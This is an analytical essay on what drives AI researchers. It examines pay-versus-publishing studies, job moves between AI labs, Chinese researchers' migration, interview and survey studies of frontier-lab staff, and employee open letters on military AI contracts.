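The choices also set limits on how much each person values publishing. Anna gave up $30,000 for it, so it must be worth at least that much to her, though her choice is consistent with a value of $31,000 or $300,000. Ben refused to give up $20,000, so it is worth less than that to him.

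In *The Price of Silence*, Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about the lowest pay they would accept for industrial research jobs that differed only in publishing opportunities. If Anna would accept $250,000 at a company that let her publish and $340,000 at an otherwise identical one that did not, her price for giving up publishing would be $90,000. If Ben named the same figure for both jobs, his price would be zero, and if the job without publishing paid $20,000 more, he would gain the full $20,000.

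Sauermann and Roach found very large differences in how much scientists cared about publishing. A significant share cared little about it, and some seemed to see it as a burden. In a later survey of over 1,900 science and engineering doctoral candidates, reported in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), they again found that some were unwilling to give up publishing.

In the earlier survey, the more able scientists wanted more money to stop publishing, mainly because they cared more about it. A company could therefore keep its research secret for less money by hiring scientists who care less about publishing, but it would risk losing more able ones. Scientists also valued publication for different reasons, such as advancing science, improving their careers or winning funding for later work, and these reasons helped to predict how much money they wanted. A scientist who publishes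 to get a better job later might stop if the company paid her enough now, while one who believes in open science might refuse.

Questions about pay could help separate the motives for speed. An economist could ask engineers the lowest salary they would accept at two otherwise identical companies in the same city, one American and one French. An American engineer who wanted much more money to work for the French company would be showing some attachment to her country. Other pairs of jobs could differ only in whether staff put their names on papers, or in whether the company was first or third in the market. People might exaggerate their principles because the salaries are imaginary, but they are more likely to notice themselves doing so when they name a salary than when they tick "extremely important".

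### Pay and publishing among AI researchers

No published study seems to have applied either method to AI researchers. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It links publication records to US Census data on employment and earnings, and follows 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, including after they stopped publishing and so dropped out of the records that most earlier studies used.

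The share of these researchers who worked in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Between 2001 and 2021, annual earnings in 2015 dollars rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million for the top 1% of AI researchers in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 for the top 1% in universities. The gap between the two groups grew fivefold, to about $1.5 million.

Researchers who moved permanently from a university to industry earned 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within academia. They also published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained many more patents. The 63% difference does not measure how much employers pay researchers to give up publishing, because the team compared different people and did not have the offers that each had refused. Moving to industry also changed much more than the right to publish, since the researchers probably gained computing power and lost tenure and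 teaching, and they may have moved to another city.

Some of the academics who stayed may have turned down a great deal of money, and others may never have had an offer. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* tracked 150,000 computer science researchers and compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the probability of moving to a top technology company within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points.

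Papers thus help researchers get industry jobs in which they will publish less. For a time, an ambitious doctoral student may behave the same way whether they want to publish or to get rich. This supports Sauermann and Roach's advice to ask why scientists value publishing.

The pay data end in 2021, before the largest offers. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*). Refusing an offer that large is much more informative about a person's motives than refusing an ordinary raise, though one would still need to know what the person already had.

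Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in summer 2025 that the company would not match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. He also said his employees were staying anyway, according to a summary by OODA Loop, a news and analysis site. An employer has an obvious reason to claim this, but staff turnover figures broadly support him.

### Moves between AI companies

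Most of the well-known figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. Its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) draws on the firm's own database of more than 650 million professionals, which SignalFire uses to spot talent and help the start-ups it has invested in build their teams. Outsiders cannot check the database's records.

According to Fortune (2025), SignalFire found that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it had hired over the previous two years, Google DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

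If SignalFire counted moves without adjusting for company size, these ratios exaggerate Anthropic's appeal. Suppose one company has 3,000 engineers and another has 1,000, and 80 engineers move from the larger to the smaller while 10 move the other way. The ratio of moves is 8 to 1, but the larger company has lost 2.7% of its engineers and the smaller one 1%, so an engineer at the larger company was only 2.7 times as likely to switch.

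Another SignalFire post, *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), puts Anthropic's acceptance rate for technical job offers at 88%. The figure is closer to Stern's kind of evidence because it includes people who refused, but it does not show what else they could have chosen.

SignalFire also praised different companies within a few months. In August 2025 it called Meta "Best in Show", with two engineers hired for every one who left, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster, but were so young and small that their retention was hard to judge. SignalFire's newest report, *State of Talent Report* (2026), has no updated retention figures for individual AI companies. It leaves Meta's AI staff out of its comparison of laboratories because LinkedIn does not list them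 separately.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British company that analysed public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent hires still employed (SignalFire, 2025) | 80% | 67% | 78% | – |
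| Hires per departure (Zeki, 2025) | 22 | 5.7 | about 2 in mid-2026 | 3 |
| Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | 152% | 97% | 27% | – |

The number of hires per departure depends heavily on growth. It equals 1 + g/d, where g is the company's yearly growth and d is the share of staff who leave in a year. If two companies each lose 10% of their staff in a year, one growing by 10% makes 2 hires per departure and one growing by 150% makes 16. Zeki's figures imply that about 7% of start-of-year staff leave Anthropic each year and 21% leave OpenAI. These are rough estimates, because the growth figures seem to be averages since 2022 and the hiring ratios are for 2025. Still, they suggest that growth does not fully explain Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI.

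DeepMind hired about 12 people for each person who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

National rivalry is very unlikely to have driven most of these moves, since Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are all American. An engineer might move because they believe one of these companies would use its lead more responsibly or help the armed forces more, but most people who move probably have more ordinary reasons.

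Nolan interviewed five current and former DeepMind employees about why people leave. They mentioned cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public, low morale, and frustration about Google's position in the AI race. The cash and shares are commercial motives. Frustration at being behind could also be commercial, or it could be about prestige, since people like to work for the company that everyone is talking about. None of the reasons concerns China. The five employees are a small sample, and they were explaining departures in general, including other people's.

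If good researchers prefer to work for the leading laboratory, one that falls behind can lose the people it needs to catch up. This risk gives managers a reason to hurry that is separate from any pressure from customers or governments. It could also make a company reluctant to slow down on its own, even if most of its staff would like the whole industry to slow down.

Another explanation, according to Zeki's analysts, is that DeepMind tightened its publishing rules. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced stricter internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, to stop competitors benefiting from its research. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

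If some scientists will accept lower pay in order to publish, as Stern, Sauermann and Roach suggest, some might also leave an employer that makes publishing harder. But the evidence from DeepMind shows only that departures rose around the time its publication rules changed. Meta began a hiring drive that summer, and shares in private AI companies were rising in value. At least 60% of the leavers went to three commercial competitors, which also have secrets to protect, so a wish to publish freely was probably not the main reason most of them left. Zeki could test the idea by checking whether DeepMind's most frequent authors left at a higher rate than colleagues who rarely published.

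Departures from the AlphaFold team show how many reasons for changing jobs can be present at once. AlphaFold is DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and 13 of the 29 authors named on the paper about its second version have left the company. DeepMind reassigned most of the original authors to other work in the year before July 2026. In June 2026 John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, and his AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel soon followed. The three may have wanted to keep working together, disliked their new assignments, liked Anthropic's approach to safety, or wanted its shares.

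A national motive may be more plausible in Europe, where Zeki found that Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI had gained most from DeepMind's decline. A French researcher who leaves DeepMind's London office for Mistral might want Europe to have its own AI, but she might equally want to live in Paris. Location was among the most common reasons doctoral graduates gave for their actual job decisions.

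### Chinese researchers in the United States

A researcher's choice of country is more relevant to national rivalry than a choice between American companies. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up a sample of 675 authors of NeurIPS 2019 papers. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities and three were elsewhere. With 100 people, the margin of error on the 87% is about 7 percentage points.

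The pattern of actual moves looks very different from what researchers had said they might do. In the 2019 survey by Zwetsloot and colleagues, 53% of those with a first degree from China who were living elsewhere put their chance of moving to China within three years above 25%. However, the 53% is not comparable with the ten who went.

Someone who puts their chance of moving at 30% still expects to stay. If people judged their own chances correctly, then based on their answers at least about 13 in 100 would move within three years. That minimum assumes that 53 had exactly a 25% chance and the other 47 had none. Ten moves in six years is below 13, but with a sample of 100 the true share of movers could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. So what researchers said and what they did are much closer than they first appear, although researchers do seem to have moved less than they expected.

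The survey included people living in Europe and elsewhere, while Sheehan and Zhuang followed only people already in the United States. Respondents also could not have foreseen the pandemic, which led China and the United States to restrict travel from early 2020. Anyone who moved to China and came back before late 2025 would count as having stayed.

Staying in the United States does not show that someone wants the country to win. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors, and many probably had families, mortgages and long-term visas. Some stayed despite feeling unwelcome. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

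The ten who went to China also seem to have had mixed reasons, though this is a guess from their jobs. Five became professors, two took leading posts at technology companies, and two founded start-ups. Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023 and has since raised more than a billion dollars. His return helped China's position in AI, but it also made him the head of a large company in his own country, working in his own language.

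High retention rates also leave out researchers who never came to the United States. Among authors at NeurIPS 2019 with a first degree from China, 56% were at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. By 2022, Chinese institutions' share of all the conference's leading authors had risen from 11% to 28%, and the American share had fallen from 59% to 42%. More Chinese researchers seem to be staying at home. Better laboratories in China, stricter American visa rules and national feeling could all have contributed, but author counts can't show how much each one did.

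### What a move leaves unexplained

An engineer who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic because she thinks it takes safety more seriously may also gain valuable shares, more computing power for her project, and the status of working on one of the strongest models. Her move would look the same in SignalFire's or Zeki's database as one made for money.

Staying is just as ambiguous. Suppose a researcher at Anthropic holds shares worth $8 million that she cannot yet sell, and Meta offers her $20 million. If she expects her shares to triple in value by the time she can sell them, staying is worth $24 million, and she can turn Meta down without any interest in safety. If she expects their value to remain at $8 million, refusing means giving up $12 million, which would be strong evidence that she values something other than money. An outside observer cannot distinguish the two cases because they differ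 only in what she expects.

Job moves are most informative when one motive conflicts with the others. A researcher who leaves a frontier lab for a nonprofit usually gives up pay and computing power, so she must strongly want something else. Among the doctoral graduates in CSET's survey, nonprofit jobs were most attractive for their social impact, but only 34% of respondents would consider taking one. A researcher who leaves a famous lab for an unknown one that pays more cares more about money than present fame, though she may hope the new lab will become famous.

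Economists could also study cases where only one condition changes. If a company signed a military contract while its pay and shares stayed the same, they could compare departures before and after the contract with those at a similar company that had not signed one. They would still need to find out whether people left because of the contract. An open letter identifies the issue, but signing one is usually a smaller sacrifice than resigning. Matching the names on letters to later job moves would therefore give better evidence than either source alone.

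## Interviews and surveys inside frontier AI companies

Job records show where AI researchers went but not why, and few outsiders have managed to ask the staff themselves. Published interviews have reached only a handful of people at frontier labs. Anthropic has surveyed its own employees, but not about competition. A nonprofit is running an anonymous survey of staff at six companies, but no results seem to be public yet.

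### Twenty-five interviews about automated research

Field and colleagues held their interviews in August and September 2025 and published the study in March 2026. They wanted to know whether researchers expected AI to take over AI research, with each generation of systems helping to build a better one, and what anyone should do about it. Competition also came up in the interviews, though it was not their main subject.

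The 25 participants were 11 current and former frontier lab staff, nine academics, three people from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits, so more than half were commenting on the companies from outside. Field and colleagues cite two earlier interview studies on the same subject, with eight and five participants. Together the three studies cover at most 38 people.

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Participants could skip any question and check their quotes before publication, and they appear in the article only as a number and a type of job. Employees of secretive companies probably would not have talked without these promises.

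The participants were likely to take the dangers of AI seriously. Field and colleagues found some of them by searching papers for terms such as "intelligence explosion", and others through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. People who worry about AI often see racing between companies as part of the problem, so this group may have brought up competition more readily than their colleagues would.

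### Turning conversations into counts

Severin Field, the first author, read the transcripts and gave passages with similar ideas the same label, or code. For example, if a participant said that releasing a model would help other companies catch up, Field could label the passage "preserving competitive advantage" and then count the transcripts with that label. Field devised the codes after reading the transcripts. This method can capture unexpected ideas, but it also gives one reader's interests a lot of influence over what gets counted.

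For four charts of participants' overall positions, the team gave Anthropic's AI model Claude one anonymised transcript at a time and instructed it to extract the relevant passages and sort the participant into a category. For the question of whether companies would release AI that could speed up AI research, the categories were "expects internal deployment", "uncertain/conditional", "expects public deployment" and no clear position.

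In studies of this kind, a second person often codes the same transcripts independently, and the researchers report how often the two agree. Field coded the transcripts alone, and the team acknowledges that it could not calculate agreement. The team also does not report checking Claude's sorting against a person's.

The article reports two different results for one of its main questions. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants (68%) expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced models for internal use. According to the results section, 20 participants addressed the question clearly, and only ten of them (50%) expected this, while four expected public release and six gave a more complicated answer. The 17 may include most of the people with complicated answers, but the team does not explain the difference.

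### Competition as a reason to withhold and to release

Field and colleagues asked participants whether, if AI could significantly speed up AI research, organisations would release such models or keep them internal. The table gives the number of transcripts in which each reason came up.

| Expected behaviour | Reason | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model internal | Keeping a competitive advantage | 12 |
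| | Limited computing power, better spent on the company's own research | 10 |
| | Security, and stopping the capabilities from spreading | 6 |
| Release the model | Financial pressure | 10 |
| | Government intervention | 7 |
| | Business model and company culture | 6 |
| | Value of specialised uses outside the company | 4 |
| | Secrets would get out anyway | 3 |

Commercial rivalry is behind the two most common reasons. A company that releases such a model gives its rivals a tool for faster research. A company that withholds it gives up revenue and may have trouble raising money, while a competitor that released its model can show investors rapid growth. The founder of a start-up evidently saw both race pressure and a desire to win, telling the team that the labs "need to and want to win against each other" and have to raise another $20 billion every year.

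Counting product launches can therefore be a misleading way to measure racing, because a laboratory that withholds its best model to pull ahead would look slower from outside.

The argument about computing power applies even to a company with no competitors. One former frontier lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do the work of researchers paid $1 million, and such a company would still want that return.

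Participants also mentioned something close to the prestige motive. They thought that a culture of boasting about capabilities, along with leaks by insiders, would help bring advances into the open. Field and colleagues do not say how many participants thought this.

When participants later discussed the risks of automated research, they raised the conflict between commercial incentives and safety in only three transcripts, meaning the pressure on companies to use new capabilities quickly for competitive advantage. Far more said that automated research would make all other AI risks worse (18 transcripts) or that society would adapt too slowly (17). In six transcripts, participants worried that whoever automated research first would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to want the right company or country to be first.

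### Why a count of mentions does not rank motives

None of the 14 interview questions was about national rivalry. Apart from the question about releasing models, the closest was an optional one on a possible treaty to stop AI from copying or improving itself autonomously. A treaty would bring other countries to mind, but the team asked whether the proposal was good and what could go wrong, not whether participants wanted their own country to lead.

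Participants still had a chance to bring up China, because the team asked whether they had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which American and Chinese AI projects race each other. However, the short description read to people who didn't know the scenario left China out. The results include no code for national rivalry, so either few participants raised the subject unprompted or Field did not think their remarks needed a separate label.

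The question about releasing models also included "making money" and research as examples of what companies might use them for. People who have just heard money mentioned are more likely to talk about it. If the interviewer had given national defence as an example, financial pressure might have come up in fewer than ten transcripts and governments in more than seven.

Even with neutral questions, the number of people who mention a reason is a poor measure of its importance. Suppose that 25 engineers each had 100 points to divide among their reasons for hurrying. Twelve give commercial rivalry 10 points each, for a total of 120, and three give national rivalry 90 points each, for a total of 270. Commercial rivalry then has four times as many mentions but less than half as many points. Field's codes record only whether a subject came up, so a passing remark counts as much as a ten-minute argument.

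The participants were also mostly predicting what companies would do. An engineer can expect her employer to guard its lead for commercial reasons while she works late because she loves the problem. The team began by asking what had brought participants to their research and what motivated them, but the article has no tally of the answers. Those answers would be better evidence of personal motives than any of the published counts, though a reason for choosing a research topic doesn't explain why someone hurries.

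### Differences between lab staff and academics

The clearest contrast in the interviews was between frontier lab researchers and academics. Most of the lab researchers thought steady improvements offered a clear path to automated AI research. Academics were more divided, and several thought there were major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. The four former lab researchers had mixed views.

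All the frontier lab participants said colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself, and that their companies encouraged this. One of them thought academics who raised the subject risked losing funding. A doctoral student said someone in academia could be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot" for ideas that circulate freely in Silicon Valley.

Participants offered several explanations. A former lab researcher emphasised that people inside the companies had watched AI improve for years and had seen successive arguments about its limits turn out to be false. Others said that the academics who believe most strongly in rapid progress often leave to join the labs. The more sceptical participants pointed to incentives, saying that labs have reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors, while academics depend on reviewers. A professor described scepticism as part of academic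 culture.

Former lab staff offer a rough way to compare these explanations, because they had the same experience and passed through the same selection as current staff but no longer have the same employer to please. They should sound like academics if incentives explain everything, and like current staff if experience or selection does. Their mixed views fit neither extreme, but there were only four of them. Some may still have owned shares in their old company, and some may have left because they disagreed with its outlook.

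Events since 2025 have favoured the lab staff's forecasts. AI now does most of the execution of research at frontier companies, which suggests that the staff's experience was informative. They may still have been biased, since an engineer with a stake in a prediction can be right.

The difference matters for race pressure because beliefs about what the winner gains can strengthen any motive. Two engineers may want equally badly for their company to win. If one expects the first company to automate its research to gain a permanent lead, and the other expects years of gradual improvement in which anyone can catch up, the one who expects a permanent lead will feel much more hurried. Greater urgency inside frontier labs therefore does not show that their staff are greedier, more patriotic or more ambitious than professors.

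Larger surveys provide little evidence on this contrast. O'Donovan and colleagues investigated whether technology companies' priorities represented AI researchers' opinions, but most of their respondents worked outside companies. Zhang and colleagues could compare industry with universities in 2019, but could not separate frontier lab staff from other industry respondents.

### Remarks about Chinese companies

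A professor at a Chinese university told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies were very focused on applications and had no thought of taking over the world. "They just want to use AI to make some money", the professor said. When the professor wrote about an intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social network, people thought it was impossible or years away. Other participants who knew Chinese research communities also described widespread scepticism, and several European participants reported the same in Germany and the United Kingdom.

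If the professor is right, Chinese companies have a commercial motive and little interest in the contest that some American executives describe. An engineer in San Francisco who works weekends because she thinks a Chinese laboratory is rushing towards superintelligence would then be mistaken about her rival, though Chinese companies might still take her employer's customers.

This is thin evidence, and Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative. Professors may not know what company founders want, and the Chinese government may have aims the companies do not share. The remarks also date from late summer 2025, and a company that cared only about applications then could have changed its mind as AI took over more research.

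### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

Anthropic surveyed a much larger group of frontier lab staff in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared their answers with those of American adults to find out why people disagree about AI's effect on the economy. According to a Korean-language summary by Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 1,334 employees from all departments answered an internal poll between 9 and 12 August. The polling company Morning Consult put mostly the same questions to 10,980 adults from an online panel.

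Published accounts give the number of employees who answered, 1,334, but not the response rate. If Anthropic had 4,000 staff at the time, about a third of them replied. Sampling error is small, with a margin under 3 points if the respondents are treated as a simple random sample. The main risk is that employees who chose to reply may differ from those who didn't, and outsiders can't judge how serious this is without a response rate. Anthropic also did not weight the answers to match the make-up of its workforce.

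| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | over half |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% of workers' time | 75% |

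Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left those people out. Counting them would reduce the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff were not offered that answer, although they could skip a question. The difference in format therefore explains only a small part of the 52-point gap.

The team also fed each person's answers into an economic model. The median member of the public's answers imply US growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's imply 17.1%. At 17.1% a year, an economy doubles in less than four and a half years. According to Park, the report stresses that the employees' answers are not the company's plans or official forecasts.

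The poll covered what AI can do, how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save and whether people who lose their jobs will find new ones, but not competition. Staff answered questions about how fast they expected AI to progress, not how fast they wanted it to. Someone can expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and wish that it would take until 2050. Adding the AI Impacts question on preferred speed would have taken each employee less than a minute and given the first large measurement of how fast frontier lab staff want AI to progress.

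The survey measures how large staff expect the economic gains from AI to be. People who expect the economy to double every few years have more reason to care who develops the technology first than people who expect a modest improvement. Those who expect AI to do most of their job by 2030 might also be in a hurry to earn as much as they can before then. The published results cannot confirm either idea, because Anthropic did not ask about motives.

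Both groups linked AI's effect on their own job to unemployment in much the same way, so Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ mainly in their experience of AI. A former lab researcher gave Field and colleagues the same explanation. Staff do have that experience. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join Anthropic. The company could separate these explanations by asking new employees the same questions on their first day and again a year later.

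Daily work with agents may also create pressure that has nothing to do with rivals. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A newsletter summary by CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, adds that the agents spend 80% of their time waiting for people to reply. An engineer with six waiting agents may answer them at midnight because she hates to leave them idle, in which case her long hours would not be a sign of race pressure.

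Staff may also be careful about what they tell their employer. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, an earlier questionnaire about how staff used AI tools, asks for respondents' names, their teams and when they joined. These questions are sensible for a study of productivity, and the answers would let researchers follow the same person over time. But employees who have filled in such a form may wonder whether the company can identify them in later surveys. They would have more reason to worry about saying that their managers rush releases than about admitting how much they use Claude.

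### An anonymous survey of staff at six companies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is an independent nonprofit that works to protect AI company employees who raise concerns. It has developed a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The core questionnaire takes five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. Staff who would rather talk can book an interview.

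Respondents do not have to name their employer, because every question is optional. AIWI says it records no IP addresses and uses no cookies, and it advises staff to answer on their own device and a private network. It does not compare or rank companies, so respondents cannot help or hurt an employer by praising or criticising it.

Such precautions seem reasonable given what employees may lose. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, published in October 2026, Koch argued that recent dismissals at OpenAI showed the dangers of leaving AI companies to supervise themselves. Koch and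 his co-authors campaign for better legal protection, so they naturally pick cases that show the need for it. But employees deciding whether to answer a survey have probably read about the same cases.

Anonymity makes it hard to know whether respondents work at the companies, so AIWI checks in four ways. It recruits through channels that give it some idea of who is likely to answer. It looks at how people move through the survey, including any inconsistencies. It asks minor questions about the industry that only people at these companies should be able to answer. After the survey closes, it removes responses that contradict themselves.

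A few impostors could skew the results. Suppose that AIWI received 180 genuine responses and 72 of them (40%) said that staff could not safely raise concerns. If 20 activists posing as employees said the same, the share would rise to 92 out of 200 (46%). Questions about office life would stop many outsiders, but not someone who left one of the companies last month, and people who value their privacy may skip them. AIWI also promises "no metadata collection" but says that it monitors "metadata on survey completion". It probably means that it records how people fill in the form but not where they are, though a nervous employee might suspect that it collects more.

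The survey covers whether staff know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and where staff can take them. Competition is not a listed topic, but it could come up, for example if employees say that launch deadlines leave no time to deal with objections. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not appear to have done so yet.

### What an employee would tell each of them

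A frontier AI company has the best list of its own staff and can get survey answers from more than a thousand of them in four days. It can also link their answers to their teams and to how long they have worked there. Its survey would be well suited to showing how expectations differ between new and experienced staff, or between researchers and salespeople. It is much less suited to finding out what people dislike about the company. An engineer who believes that her team cut short its testing because a competitor was about to launch is unlikely to write this in her employer's survey, and the employer is unlikely to ask. Outsiders also see only the results that the company publishes.

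An outside anonymous survey gives an employee a safer place to report shortened testing. But AIWI has no list of employees to sample from, so it can't calculate a meaningful response rate, and people with complaints have the most reason to look for the survey. If 50 people reported rushed testing, readers would know that the problem existed at one or more companies, but not whether those 50 were most of the staff who had noticed it or a small minority.

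An interviewer could ask her whether she would have minded less if the competitor had been French, or if her shares had not depended on the launch. The interviewer could also ask whether anyone mentioned China when the team made the decision. Her answers could begin to separate her motives from her employer's. But the interviewer knows who she is, and each interview takes an hour, so there will be few of them.

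The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers could readily name ethical risks in what they built, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to act. If the same is true at frontier labs, an engineer's work on a rushed launch may reflect how little say she has rather than what she wants.

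*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study which found that AI workers with safety concerns did not raise them in meetings, for fear of damaging their reputations. "AI workers" is a broad term, so the study may have included few people from frontier labs. But if lab staff behave similarly, the participants who told Field and colleagues that their coworkers shared their views may have overestimated how much their coworkers agreed with them.

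A few people speak openly after they leave. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who gave up his equity to leave Anthropic, told the news site Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". This is an unusually direct description of race pressure from a former frontier lab employee, and the equity he gave up makes it hard to dismiss as empty talk. He is still one person, though, and people who give up shares in protest are likely to be more critical of the company than those who stay. It is also unclear whether he meant competition with American companies, Chinese ones or both.

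A company could combine the strengths of these methods by giving its staff list to a university. The university would send everyone an anonymous link, publish the questions and the response rate, and interview respondents who volunteered. It would need the right to publish the results even if the company disliked them.

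## Open letters signed by company staff

More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed public letters in 2026, many times the number that researchers have interviewed. Signatories address an open letter to someone with power, such as a chief executive or a government, and publish it to show how many people support it.

Signing an open letter is usually riskier than answering a survey but less drastic than an action such as resigning. Unlike an anonymous survey respondent, someone who signs under her own name reveals her views to her manager, her colleagues and any future employer, and may lose a promotion for it. But she usually did not write the text and must accept all or none of it, so her signature doesn't show which sentence persuaded her.

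The number of signatures on an open letter doesn't show how many employees disagree with it. If 1,000 of a company's 10,000 employees sign a letter, and all of them agree with it, then at least 10% of the staff agree. The other 9,000 may have refused, never heard of the letter, or agreed without signing, so the true share could be anything from 10% to 100%. A random sample of 200 employees would give a much better estimate if most of them answered, but it would show less than a signed letter does about how much employees were willing to risk.

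### Project Maven

Most later staff letters are modelled on the one that Google employees signed in 2018 against Project Maven, which involved analysing drone footage. Google's managers first defended the contract, and several employees resigned before the company gave it up. Google then published principles promising not to develop AI for weapons. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work (Nolan 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

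The Google staff persuaded their employer, but the DOD still got its software. An engineer who wants to stop a project therefore has to consider what other companies will do, even if her own managers listen to her. Google removed the promise about weapons from its website in February 2025.

### Letters on military use in 2026

Staff began to organise again in February 2026, when Anthropic and the DOD were arguing over a contract. Anthropic wanted to bar its AI model Claude from being used for mass surveillance inside the United States and for weapons that kill without human oversight. The DOD wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to demand the same limits for Google's Gemini models.

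Employees of Google and OpenAI also signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their leaders to refuse the DOD's demands together. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the evening of 26 February. A little later, Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* put the total at over 450, with about half of the signatories giving their names. The total was nearly 900 by 10 March. The organisers said they verified the signatures and had no ties to any AI company.

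The signatories wrote that officials were "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". This is commercial rivalry over contract terms, not speed. The fear was reasonable, since OpenAI reached its own agreement with the DOD within hours after Anthropic's negotiations collapsed.

The DOD then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a brief in its support. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness". So people who wanted limits on the military use of AI also appealed to the national interest, and someone who opposes a DOD contract may still have a geopolitical motive. But a legal brief uses the arguments most likely to persuade a judge, so this one is weak evidence of why the employees signed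 it.

In April the dispute reached Google, where more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to reject a contract to use Gemini in classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They pointed out that Google could not monitor what its AI did on classified networks, which are cut off from the internet, so it would have to rely on the DOD's account. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their warning that such systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes".

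Google signed the contract anyway. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*) that the letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May. That is about 0.5% of the nearly 200,000 people who work for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Even if every signatory had worked at DeepMind, they would have been about a tenth of its staff. In the 2019 survey of conference authors, 45% said they would sign a petition if their organisation worked on lethal autonomous weapons.

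The gap is large, but it could have causes other than people exaggerating in surveys. The contract was for general-purpose AI, not specifically for weapons, and Alphabet employs many people who have nothing to do with AI. Some staff had not heard of the letter, because Google had told them little about the contract. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, said that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened employees' position. The number of signatures therefore depends on how easily staff can reach one another and how safe they feel in their jobs, as well as on what they think.

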